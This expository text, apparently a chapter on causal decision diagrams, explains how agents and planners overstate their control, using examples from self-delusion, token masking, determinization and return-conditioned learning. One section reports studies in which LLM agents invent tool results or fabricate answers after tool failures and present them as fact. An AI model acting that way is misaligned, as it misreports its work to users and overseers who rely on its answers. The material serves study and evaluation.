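The hospital could easily confuse the two. Suppose the figure of 0.95 comes from the records of other hospitals that pay for extra staff. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that half of all hospitals are well run, and that 90% of these pay for the extra staff, compared with 10% of the rest. With the extra staff in place, clinicians check 98% of the time at well-run hospitals and 68% of the time elsewhere. Nine in ten of the hospitals in the records are therefore well run, and the overall rate of checking in the records is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95.

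But paying for staff does not make a hospital well run. If the managers don't know which kind of hospital theirs is, they should expect a rate of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.83. Staffed A is then worth 20 × 0.83 − 13 = 3.6, so tool B, at 4, is the better purchase. Every node in the diagram had the right shape and the analyst read every record correctly, but the recommendation was wrong because it relied on results from hospitals that had chosen to pay for staff.

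### The prize and the frog

An agent can make the same mistake about its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

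Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. As a predictor of the expert, the model works perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. If the expert then opens box 1, the model conditions on that:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1

It predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because the expert knew.

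Now the model plays in the expert's place. It still gives each box a probability of ½, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If the program then conditions on this pick as it did on the expert's, the formula again gives a probability of 1 that the box holds the prize. It would do so whichever box the model picked, though half the time the box will hold a frog. The program has treated the model's random pick as evidence of where the prize is, as if someone who knew had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

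The remedy is to treat the pick as an intervention. That cuts the arrow from θ to a, because the location of the prize played no part in the model's choice:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The model can still learn from what it finds. If box 1 holds a frog, the prize must be in box 2. Writing o for the observed result, the two ways of updating after a complete turn are:

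P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". Intervening removes the middle factor, which is the evidence the action would have given if the expert had chosen it.

That factor can outweigh what the agent sees. In a second example, Ortega and colleagues used a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model imitates the expert, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by three (0.25 / 0.75). But a model that conditions on its own pull also multiplies those odds by six (0.6 / 0.1). The odds therefore double, so the model assigns arm 3 a higher probability of being best each time it pulls that arm and wins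 nothing.

Arm 1 was the best. In one run with conditioning, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five payouts. In a second it settled mostly on arm 2, and in a third it found arm 1. In all three runs with intervening, the model tried more arms at first and was pulling mostly arm 1 by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation of the odds explains their results.

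The correction depends on having the right diagram. Suppose someone waits to see which box the player picks and then puts the prize in it. The arrow now runs from a to θ, because picking box 1 causes the prize to be there. Recordings of the two versions of the game would look the same, so the model could not work out which version it is playing from any number of them.

Language models can make the same mistake because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and later goes back to cheeseburgers. They expect the effect to be small when observations make the hidden facts clear and large when those facts stay ambiguous. Their argument about language models is theoretical, and the dialogue illustrates it without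 testing a model. They also point out that conditioning on a desired goal is the same kind of delusion.

In the proposed training method, the model acts first, and the expert then says what they would have done at that point. The less probability the model gave to that answer, the larger its penalty. The method needs an expert available during training rather than recordings, because once the model does something the recorded expert did not, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

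### Text that a tool returns

Developers of language-model agents have to mark which parts of a single stream of text are actions and which are observations. For example, an agent writes a search query, the results appear below it, and the agent continues writing. The model receives all of this text as tokens (words or parts of words), and a given token is the same whether the agent or the search engine produced it.

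The difference matters in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. The training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored better than expected, and lowers it for those that scored worse. Leaving aside the terms that keep each update small, it maximises:

(1 / Σₜ Iₜ) · Σₜ Iₜ · Aₜ · log π(yₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability the model gives it, and Aₜ measures how much better the attempt went than expected. The mask Iₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if a tool returned it. Without the mask, training would also raise the probability of search results that happened to accompany good answers, as if the model could choose what the search engine finds.

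*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mask matters by training a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine over Wikipedia, once with the mask and once without. Across seven sets of questions, the version with the mask gave exactly the right answer 43.1% of the time on average, against 34.3% without it, and it did better on every set. The comparison used a single model and training algorithm, but a gap of almost nine points is large for a change to which tokens count in training.

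The mask removes the tool's text from the training objective but leaves it in the model's context. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which describes an agent that queries databases, the returned rows remain visible so that later steps can depend on them. A causal influence diagram would show the model's tokens as decision nodes and the tool's tokens as chance nodes, with information links from the chance nodes to the decisions that follow. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building the mask segment by segment during the attempt and halting the program if the mask and the text differ in length.

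A result from September 2026 seems at first to contradict all this. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, studied the stage before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to imitate recorded attempts. Developers usually mask the tool's text at this stage too. Zhang and colleagues trained some models the usual way and others to predict the output of the computer's terminal as well, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. On 89 command-line tasks, the share the models solved was:

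| Model size and number of attempts | Imitation of actions only | Actions and terminal output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 4 billion, at least one success in sixteen | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 billion, one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 8 billion, at least one success in sixteen | 23.6% | 27.0% |

The gap in the second row is well within the statistical error, and the usual method did better in the third row. Still, predicting the terminal's output seems to have helped more often than not. Models trained only to imitate actions were worse at predicting that output than before this training.

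The two findings are consistent. Learning to predict what the terminal prints after each command means estimating the probabilities in a chance node, which any agent may need to do. Weighting the same tokens by the attempt's score treats them as the agent's choices. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the terminal's output out of the reinforcement-learning objective. They also tried a variant that predicted observations during reinforcement learning, using a separate term that did not depend on the score.

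Masking applies during training and does not stop a deployed agent from writing the tool's output itself. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested thirteen models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The share of runs in which an agent reported results without running any tool ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models. The nine proprietary models skipped the tools in 469 runs, and in 462 of these the model wrote its tool request and final answer in a single response. The program around the model accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. The rates depend heavily on that program. One model called tools in 61% of runs with it, but in 93.5% when using the model's own built-in format for tool calls. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old by 2026.

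This is overstated control in the software itself, because the program let the model fill in a chance node. One remedy is to stop the model from writing as soon as it makes a request and have the program insert the reply, as Search-R1 does.

An agent may also invent a result when the tool runs and fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents faulty tools in 2,100 runs. Between 6% and 26% of runs, depending on the agent, ended with a wrong answer presented as fact. The problem was worst when the tool returned only part of the data. A monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tool's records reduced such answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that the behaviour depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Instructions to the agent helped if they named an alternative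 to answering. In the diagram, the chance node needs a value for "the tool returned nothing usable", and the policy needs an action for that value.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, describes a version of this mistake in which the agent states that it cannot call its tools, assumes what a log file would show, and then cites the assumed log as evidence. None of these studies establishes that the cause is the self-delusion of the prize-or-frog game. In that game the agent draws the wrong inference from an action it really took, whereas these agents reason from observations they never made.

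### Finding the decisions by experiment

A program can record who wrote each token, but most systems don't. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for decision nodes, based on the idea that an agent would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The test has five steps:

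1. Pair each variable with a "mechanism", which sets how that variable depends on its causes. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the likely position of the cheese.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and record which ones respond. The mouse must have a chance to learn of the change, for instance over many trials. If the cheese moves to the left, or the ice starts to reverse most steps, the mouse's rule changes.
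3. Cut the suspected decision off from its effects and repeat. If stepping left or right made no difference to where the mouse ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the cheese. A true decision stops responding at this point.
4. Cut each suspected goal off from its own effects. The mouse stops caring about the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is only a means. It still responds to changes in the cheese, which is therefore a goal.
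5. Mark as decisions the variables whose mechanisms respond to a goal in this way, mark the goals as utilities, and mark everything else as chance. Decisions and utilities that these responses connect belong to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this test recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism. Few real systems allow such experiments, but the test also works as a thought experiment.

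Clinicians at the hospital would probably check tool A less if they learned that it had stopped making mistakes. If checking had no effect on patients, they would have no reason to respond to this news. Checking is therefore a decision, but the clinicians make it, so it remains a circle in the managers' diagram. As with levers, the planner still has to identify who makes the decision.

The test is weakest on that question. Kenton and colleagues report that it fails when two agents share a goal. In their example, a robot helps a person whose preferences it cannot see directly, and the method assigns both sets of decisions to a single agent. If the managers and clinicians both cared only about patients, the method would merge them too. The managers might then treat the checking as their own choice and again get a value of 10. Shared goals are common within organisations, so this is a serious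 gap for anyone reviewing a plan.

The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a real decision, the method marks the things it directly affects as decisions instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the mouse counts as an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in an otherwise identical model without them. It also objects that the verdict is all or nothing, and offers a graded measure based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement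 learning, since the training adapts but the finished policy is fixed.

Despite these limits, the test has exposed a mistake in a published safety analysis. Everitt and colleagues had proposed a recommendation system that is rewarded for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The model would represent the user's opinions before any recommendations, and their diagram seemed to show that the system had no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues asked where the model would come from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The original diagram had no arrow for this dependence. It might still be correct if developers built the model some other way, but readers could not tell from the diagram alone which method was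 intended.

### Chosen actions and executed actions

Sometimes an agent's action needs two nodes, one for the action it chooses and one for the action that takes place. A robot may choose to move forward but fail to move because a supervisor stops it or a motor fails. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add this possibility to the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. They write π for the agent's policy and P_A(a | π, s) for the probability that action a takes place in state s. In the standard model, the chosen action always takes place, but in a modified-action process it may not, for example when a supervisor blocks certain actions regardless of the policy.

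A robot can choose between two routes. On the first, it can attempt a fast delivery worth 10, but a supervisor stops it half the time, leaving it with 0. The second route has no supervisor and is worth 8. The first is worth 5 on average, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the second.

Whether a learning algorithm finds that answer depends on how it handles the difference between the chosen action and the executed one. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those that earn the most, learn from the real totals and take the second route. Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement-learning algorithms, instead looks for values that satisfy:

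Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

This sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward, R, plus the value of the best action in the next state, s′, discounted by a factor γ. Using the maximum amounts to assuming that the agent will get to carry out that best action. The equation doesn't include the supervisor, so Q-learning values the first route at 10 before discounting and takes it. Langlois and Everitt prove more generally that a policy that satisfies this equation is optimal for a world in which nobody modifies the actions. A third algorithm, Sarsa, can either ignore modifications or account for them, depending on whether the programmer gives it the next action that the policy chose or the next one that took place.

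Q-learning therefore overstates the agent's control, which a designer may want. A robot that ignores the supervisor when it plans has no incentive to avoid supervision. But it will not protect its motors either, because the equation leaves out damage in the same way.

The diagram can represent this with a square for the chosen action and a circle for the executed one. Langlois and Everitt drew the whole policy as a decision node, with an arrow into it from the rule for modifying actions. Kenton and colleagues redrew the diagram because a reader could take that arrow to mean that the agent sees each override before it acts. In their version, the agent sees only the current state when it chooses, so it has no advance notice of any particular override. The rule for modifying actions is a mechanism, which can shape the policy during training.

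## Checking whether a planner relies on good luck

Q-learning assumes that the agent's chosen actions will take place, but it leaves their results to chance. Some planning programs search for a route to the goal as if they could choose those results too. In many problems this does little harm, because bad luck adds only a few extra steps. A reviewer therefore has to check whether a planner relies on good luck and whether bad luck would matter.

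### A planner that chooses its own outcomes

Programs that plan for a world without chance are very fast. FF-Replan uses one of them, called FF, to plan for a world with chance. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Rewrite the problem so that every action has one certain result. Planning researchers call this determinization.
2. Have FF find a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal.
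3. Carry out the sequence until something unexpected happens.
4. Plan again from the new state, using the same rewritten problem.

Two kinds of determinization remove the probabilities from a planning problem by giving each action a single certain outcome. Suppose that a drive to the next town succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in a flat tyre with probability 0.1. Single-outcome determinization keeps only one result, usually the most likely, so in the rewritten problem the tyre never goes flat. All-outcomes determinization splits the drive into two actions, "drive and arrive" and "drive and get a flat tyre", and lets the planner choose either.

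All-outcomes determinization overstates the agent's control by design, because it turns each cell of a decision table into a separate row. In the hospital example, it would produce the action "buy A and have clinicians check it", worth 10, and the planner would choose it.

FF-Replan can even make plans that rely on an action failing. In the competition's block-stacking problems, an attempt to pick up a block sometimes fails and leaves the block on the table. Putting a block on the table deliberately takes two actions, so FF can save one by choosing the outcome in which the pickup fails. Yoon and his co-authors suspect that this shortcut is why FF solved some large problems faster when it could choose from all the outcomes.

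The all-outcomes version takes an action only if some sequence beginning with that action has a chance of reaching the goal. This is a modest guarantee, and Cimatti and colleagues call such plans "weak".

### The competitions of 2004 and 2006

The single-outcome version won the International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, which surprised researchers because most other entries reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Each planner had 30 attempts at each problem. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems.

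Fourteen of the 20 problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, and a failure in these cost only time. The all-outcomes version succeeded in every attempt at all fourteen, and the single-outcome version did so at twelve. The remaining problems were more revealing. These are the successful attempts out of 30 on five of them:

| Problem | Can a failure be permanent? | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
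| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, with a breakdown service | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, without a breakdown service | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi, with risky double moves | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Blocks that may explode | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Air travel, with steps that rarely succeed | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The two driving problems are nearly the same, differing mainly in whether the driver can call a breakdown service for a spare tyre. In both, the car can take a route with spare tyres along it or one with none. If the driver can call for a spare, the choice of route hardly matters, and both versions of FF-Replan always arrived. Without the breakdown service, a flat tyre with no spare is a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Both versions then arrived in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner arrived every time.

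Single-outcome determinization can overstate a planner's control in one problem and understate it in another. It understates control in the air travel problem, where each leg of the journey needs a completing action that seldom works but that the planner can repeat until it succeeds. The determinization keeps only the most likely result, which is failure, so no one ever arrives in the rewritten problem and FF finds no plan.

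FF-Replan did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran its all-outcomes version on the competition's 135 problems, which came in nine groups. This version had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight groups, and the highest of any planner in five. Three of those five groups contained dead ends, which looks like evidence that dead ends matter less than the driving problem suggested.

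Yoon and colleagues examined the results and blamed the test problems. Many of the 2006 driving problems needed no careful choice of route, and on others FF-Replan seemed to have succeeded only because it happened to get no flat tyres. The exploding-block problems were also much easier than those of 2004. Yoon and colleagues proposed that organisers of future competitions run a replanner on candidate problems and make sure that it fails on some of them.

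Success rates also hide wasted effort. On the 2006 block-stacking problems, FF-Replan took 73 actions on average when it succeeded. A planner called FOALP solved every problem in that group and averaged 37.

### When the shortcut is harmless

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when discarding the probabilities makes a planner do worse. According to a summary by treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a problem has to meet three conditions:

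- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths divide, the agent's choice of action affects which one it takes.
- The agent can avoid a dead end, but not trivially. Some action on the way to the goal carries a higher risk of the dead end than an alternative does, and either action might still lead to the goal.

The last condition excludes dead ends that no choice could avoid. It also excludes actions that can't lead to the goal, which no sensible planner would take anyway.

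In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If she calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If she climbs down without it, she has a 40% chance of falling and breaking her neck. Climbing is the shorter route and usually works, so a planner that uses single-outcome determinization chooses it. A planner that uses all-outcomes determinization chooses it too, because it treats "climb down safely" as an action like any other.

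A third method keeps all the outcomes but gives each one a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The safe climb then has a penalty of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has none, so the planner calls for help. This works in the roof example but not in general, because the planner looks for the single most probable path to the goal and ignores how many paths an action opens up. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise kills the agent, while another leads with equal probability to ten different places, all of them safe and one penalty-free step from the goal. The second action always succeeds, but each of its ten paths has a probability of only 0.1, so the planner chooses the first action, which kills the agent half the time.

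Discarding the probabilities is thus harmless if the agent can undo any failure and loses little by trying again. Röger and Keller (2018), in *F6. Determinization-based Algorithms*, add that the method suits actions that either work or fail, and problems where nobody trusts the probabilities. They also warn that in the worst case the planner gets stuck in a loop. The hospital could safely use this approach to choose a supplier of printer paper, since it could switch after a bad delivery, but not to choose a triage tool, because a new plan would not help a patient whom the tool had already missed.

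### Planning in hindsight

FF-Replan would be less optimistic if its planner had to accept the outcomes it was given. Hindsight optimization randomly draws the outcome of every action at every future moment and gives these outcomes to the planner, which finds the best plan for that future. The process then repeats with another future. In the version that Yoon and colleagues sketched in 2007, the agent takes the action that most often comes first in these plans. They also built a prototype of a simpler method, which simulates each available action several times, runs FF-Replan from each result, and averages the lengths of the resulting plans. The prototype clearly improved on FF-Replan in the 2006 exploding-block problems.

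The planner in hindsight optimization can't choose the future, but it does know it in advance, which a real agent would not. With the notation used for the hospital, the three ways of valuing a decision are always in this order:

maxₐ,ₛ u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

All-outcomes determinization is meant to compute the left term, hindsight gives the middle term, and the right term is what the agent can expect. The state s must not depend on the act, as with the hospital's three groups of clinicians. With those groups as s, the three terms are 10, 8.65 and 6. The diagram with the false information link also gave 8.65.

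Counting first actions can produce a bad choice as well as an inflated value. Plain A is the best purchase for the largest of the hospital's three groups, so it easily gets the highest count, although it is worth 2 and staffed A is worth 6. Averaging each purchase's value over the futures would correct this, because the hospital makes only one decision. If the hospital had later decisions to make, the average would still be calculated as if it made each of them knowing the future.

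In *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) found that a hindsight planner beat FF-Replan on many problems, but they also gave examples where it goes wrong. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*, Yoon, Ruml and colleagues said the method was effective but needed a great deal of computation, because it has to solve a planning problem for every future it samples.

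Planners continued to use determinization after FF-Replan. Röger and Keller note that every winner of the competition's probabilistic tracks from 2004 to 2018 used it in some form. The 2008 winner, RFF, kept adding plans for outcomes it had not yet covered, and stopped when the probability of reaching an uncovered outcome fell below a threshold. The 2011 and 2014 winners used determinization only to estimate quickly which actions looked promising, then chose an action using a search that could correct the estimate.

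### Learning from runs that went well

A learned model can rely on luck without searching over outcomes. In return-conditioned learning, developers train a model on recordings of past behaviour to predict the next action from the current state and the return, which is the total reward the run earned. They then give the model the current state and a high return, and the agent takes the predicted action. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is the best-known example.

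The developers are in effect asking what agents did in the runs that went well, but some of those runs went well by luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) demonstrate this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a one-move game. One of its three actions always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of them loses 2.5 on average but pays 1 half the time. The recordings come from a player who picked actions at random.

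Suppose the developers ask for a return of 1. By Bayes' rule, the model should give each action this probability:

P(a | return = 1) ∝ P(a) · P(return = 1 | a)

The recorded player chose every action equally often, so only the last factor matters. It is 1 for the safe action, ½ for this gamble and 0 for the other one. The model therefore plays safe two-thirds of the time and gambles one-third of the time, for an average return of:

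⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

With a target return of 1, the agent loses money, even though it could have earned 1 every time. More recordings would not help, because the model correctly predicts that a third of the players in runs that returned 1 had gambled. The mistake is to use that prediction as a policy, which confuses conditioning on a whole run with intervening on it.

Such failures went unnoticed partly because the usual tests involved little or no randomness. In a robot simulation or an Atari game, an agent can often repeat a sequence of actions that once worked and get the same result.

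### Goals that do not depend on luck

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which goals a model trained in this way can reliably achieve. It assumes unlimited recordings, perfect training, and a goal that at least some recorded runs met. The model then achieves the goal consistently if and only if, at every moment t:

P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, goal met)

Here s₀ is the starting state, the a's are the actions so far, and sₜ is the state they lead to. The equation means that if you already know the actions, you learn nothing more about how the environment behaved from hearing that the run met its goal. The goal "Get a return of 1" violates the equation because half of all recorded gambles succeeded, but every recorded gamble that returned 1 did. The goal "Take the safe action" satisfies the equation.

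Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's return with a number that luck does not affect. It has three phases:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help a second network predict the agent's actions, and penalises clusters that help a third network predict the environment's next state. A cluster should end up describing how the agent behaved and not how lucky it was.
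2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. The developers train the policy as before, but give it these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, the winning and losing runs of the same gamble fall into one cluster, which is labeled with their average return, −2.5. Only safe runs are labeled 1, so a model asked for 1 always plays safe. Because the labels are averages, a single run can still return less than its label in games where every action carries some risk.

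Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, which also learns from recordings but estimates the value of each action. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the recorded players always played there. In their version of 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, the agent has to make a 128 tile. The best possible average return is 1 in all three games.

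| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for Decision Transformer is doubtful because the paper's table gives 0.8, but according to its text, return conditioning never averaged more than 0.2 in that game. ESPER has the best score, or ties for it, with either figure. Conservative Q-Learning also solved the gambling game, so learning from recordings was not the problem. In 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000 of them, as expected from the argument based on Bayes' rule.

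Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, objected that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards and can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average return. In their example, a model asked for a return of 100 chooses an action with a 1% chance of earning 100, for an average of 1, over an action that always earns 10.

Their method takes its name from the Stoic advice to separate what one can control from what one cannot. A network summarises the rest of each recorded run in a variable z, and the policy learns to predict actions from the past and z. So that z can't carry any luck, they impose two constraints at every moment:

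MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Once the past and the current action are known, z must not help to predict the next reward, rₜ, or the next state, sₜ₊₁, though it can still describe what the agent will do later. To act, the program draws many values of z, estimates the average return that follows from each, and gives the policy the value with the highest estimate. The agent thus maximises over its own behaviour and averages over everything else. Yang and colleagues report that the method did significantly better than Decision Transformer where rewards and transitions were highly random.

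*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) argues that both methods are hard to use in traffic because they depend on learning how the environment behaves, and other drivers are difficult to model. Its system, UNREST, trains two networks to predict the return. One receives the state that follows the latest action and the other does not. If their predictions differ a lot, the environment's response to that action had a large effect. In such stretches, UNREST imitates the recorded driver and ignores the return. Elsewhere it conditions only on the reward up to the next uncertain moment. In a driving simulator, it beat strong alternatives by 5.2 points in familiar scenarios and 6.5 in new ones. Other successors, such as ACT and CGDT, condition on estimated values and don't try to remove the luck explicitly.

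### When a model predicts the average future

Planners that use latent world models have a different weakness. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) shows that they go wrong when some outcomes are permanent. A latent world model compresses a camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the embedding that will follow each action. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal image.

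In their example, the direct path to a goal takes 10 steps and crosses thin ice. (A step is a block of five small actions.) The ice breaks half the time, and the agent is then stuck until the episode ends at step 50. A detour takes 20 steps. The direct path averages:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

The detour is clearly better, but the planner chooses to cross the ice. Developers train the model to minimise its squared error, so it predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. That mean lies between an agent that has crossed and an agent that has fallen through, so the planner's predictions never include a fall. Even if they did, a fallen agent near the goal could score better than a safe one halfway round the detour.

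This differs from FF-Replan's mistake, although both planners walk onto the ice. For a plan a, the possible scores are:

| What the planner scores | Formula | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best outcome | maxₛ u(a, s) | Never too low, and too high whenever outcomes differ in value |
| The average outcome | u(a, E[s]) | Too high or too low, depending on the problem |
| The average value of the outcomes | E[u(a, s)] | None, if the probabilities are right |

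A planner that averages outcomes makes a different mistake from one that treats chance as its own choice. It doesn't account for how much the outcomes vary, which can lead it to take too little risk as well as too much. Suppose a push always sends a ball past a post, on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The average path runs into the post, so the planner would reject a good push. The fix is to have the planner evaluate several separate futures, whereas the fix for a planner that picks outcomes is to remove them from its search.

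Chowdhury and colleagues call their planner Contingent Latent Planning, or CoLaP. It leaves the world model as it is and adds three components.

The future sampler draws eight possible futures for each plan, so that some of them include the fall. Its developers trained it on 5,000 episodes that were not used to train the world model, because the model partly memorises its training episodes, which makes its errors on them misleadingly small. All the plans share the same random draws, so luckier draws can't make one plan look better than another. The developers also used the simulator's record of the agent's position to find where random outcomes could occur, and trained the sampler on more of those moments. A real robot might not have such a record.

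A learned time-to-goal replaces the distance to the goal image. It estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The estimate can differ by direction, which matters because falling takes only one step. If the way back counted as equally short, a fall could never add more than one step to the estimated time. CoLaP infers that an outcome is permanent when no recorded episode recovers from it. However, the recordings may contain no recoveries only because nobody attempted one. The planner would then treat a reversible setback as permanent, overlooking control the agent has.

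The last component, branching, gives each plan an alternative continuation that depends on what the agent observes after one or two steps. In the example, there are two doors, each 10 steps away, and one is locked at random. A wrong guess adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 14 on average. A 2-step detour to a switch reveals which door is locked, for a total of 12 steps. A planner that commits to one sequence of actions gains nothing from looking at the switch. A hindsight planner would also skip the switch, because every future it considers already specifies which door is locked.

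They tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, with 200 episodes for each. LeWM is the world model that all the planners share, and its own planner is the natural point of comparison. The figures are percentages of episodes that reached the goal:

| Task | LeWM's planner | Best of the nine alternatives | CoLaP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thin ice | 75.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0 | 79.0 | 83.5 |
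| Random pushes, nothing permanent | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Locked door | 0.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| Robot arm, thin hazard | 60.5 | 79.0 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, wide hazard | 57.0 | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| Pushing a block past a pit | 37.5 | 42.0 | 13.5 |
| Pushing a block, pusher may fall | 46.0 | 65.5 | 50.5 |
| Carrying a cube past a hole | 0.0 | 32.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 45.4 | 60.0 | 66.8 |

The last row compares whole methods, so its 60.0 is the average of the best single alternative, a planner that used the same sampler but committed to one sequence of actions. CoLaP led or tied on the six tasks without objects to move, and lost to simple learned policies on the other three. On those three, planning with this world model fails even without the hazard. With the cube, the embedding barely encodes the cube's position. With the pit, CoLaP avoids the danger, but knowing the risk better helps it little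 because it looks only five steps ahead and rarely finds its way round. LeWM's planner pushes straight across and succeeds more often.

Chowdhury and colleagues then removed components on four tasks where the basic planner nearly always succeeds when the hazard is switched off. The bare planner reached the goal in 55.4% of episodes. Adding only the sampler raised this to 61.9%, and adding only the time-to-goal raised it to 67.9%, but adding both raised it to 88.9%, because the planner has to both predict the fall and count it as a disaster. Branching raised the total only slightly, to 91.4%, because the ice gives no warning. A time-to-goal that was the same in both directions did no better than the original distance. Extra computing could not replace the sampled futures either, since a planner with one predicted future and over 20 times as many candidate plans still trailed by 12 to 26 points.

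### Checks on a planner

A reviewer can run the most useful check without understanding how the planner works. Before each run, record the return that the planner predicts or was asked to deliver, and afterwards compare it with what the agent got. Suppose that a return-conditioned model learned from many hospitals like the one in the example, which had picked among the three purchases at random. Its results would be:

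| Value requested | What hospitals with that value had bought | Average value achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Tool A | 2 |
| 7 | Tool A with extra staffing | 6 |
| 4 | Tool B | 4 |

The most ambitious request earns the least. A reviewer who saw only the first two columns would have no reason for suspicion.

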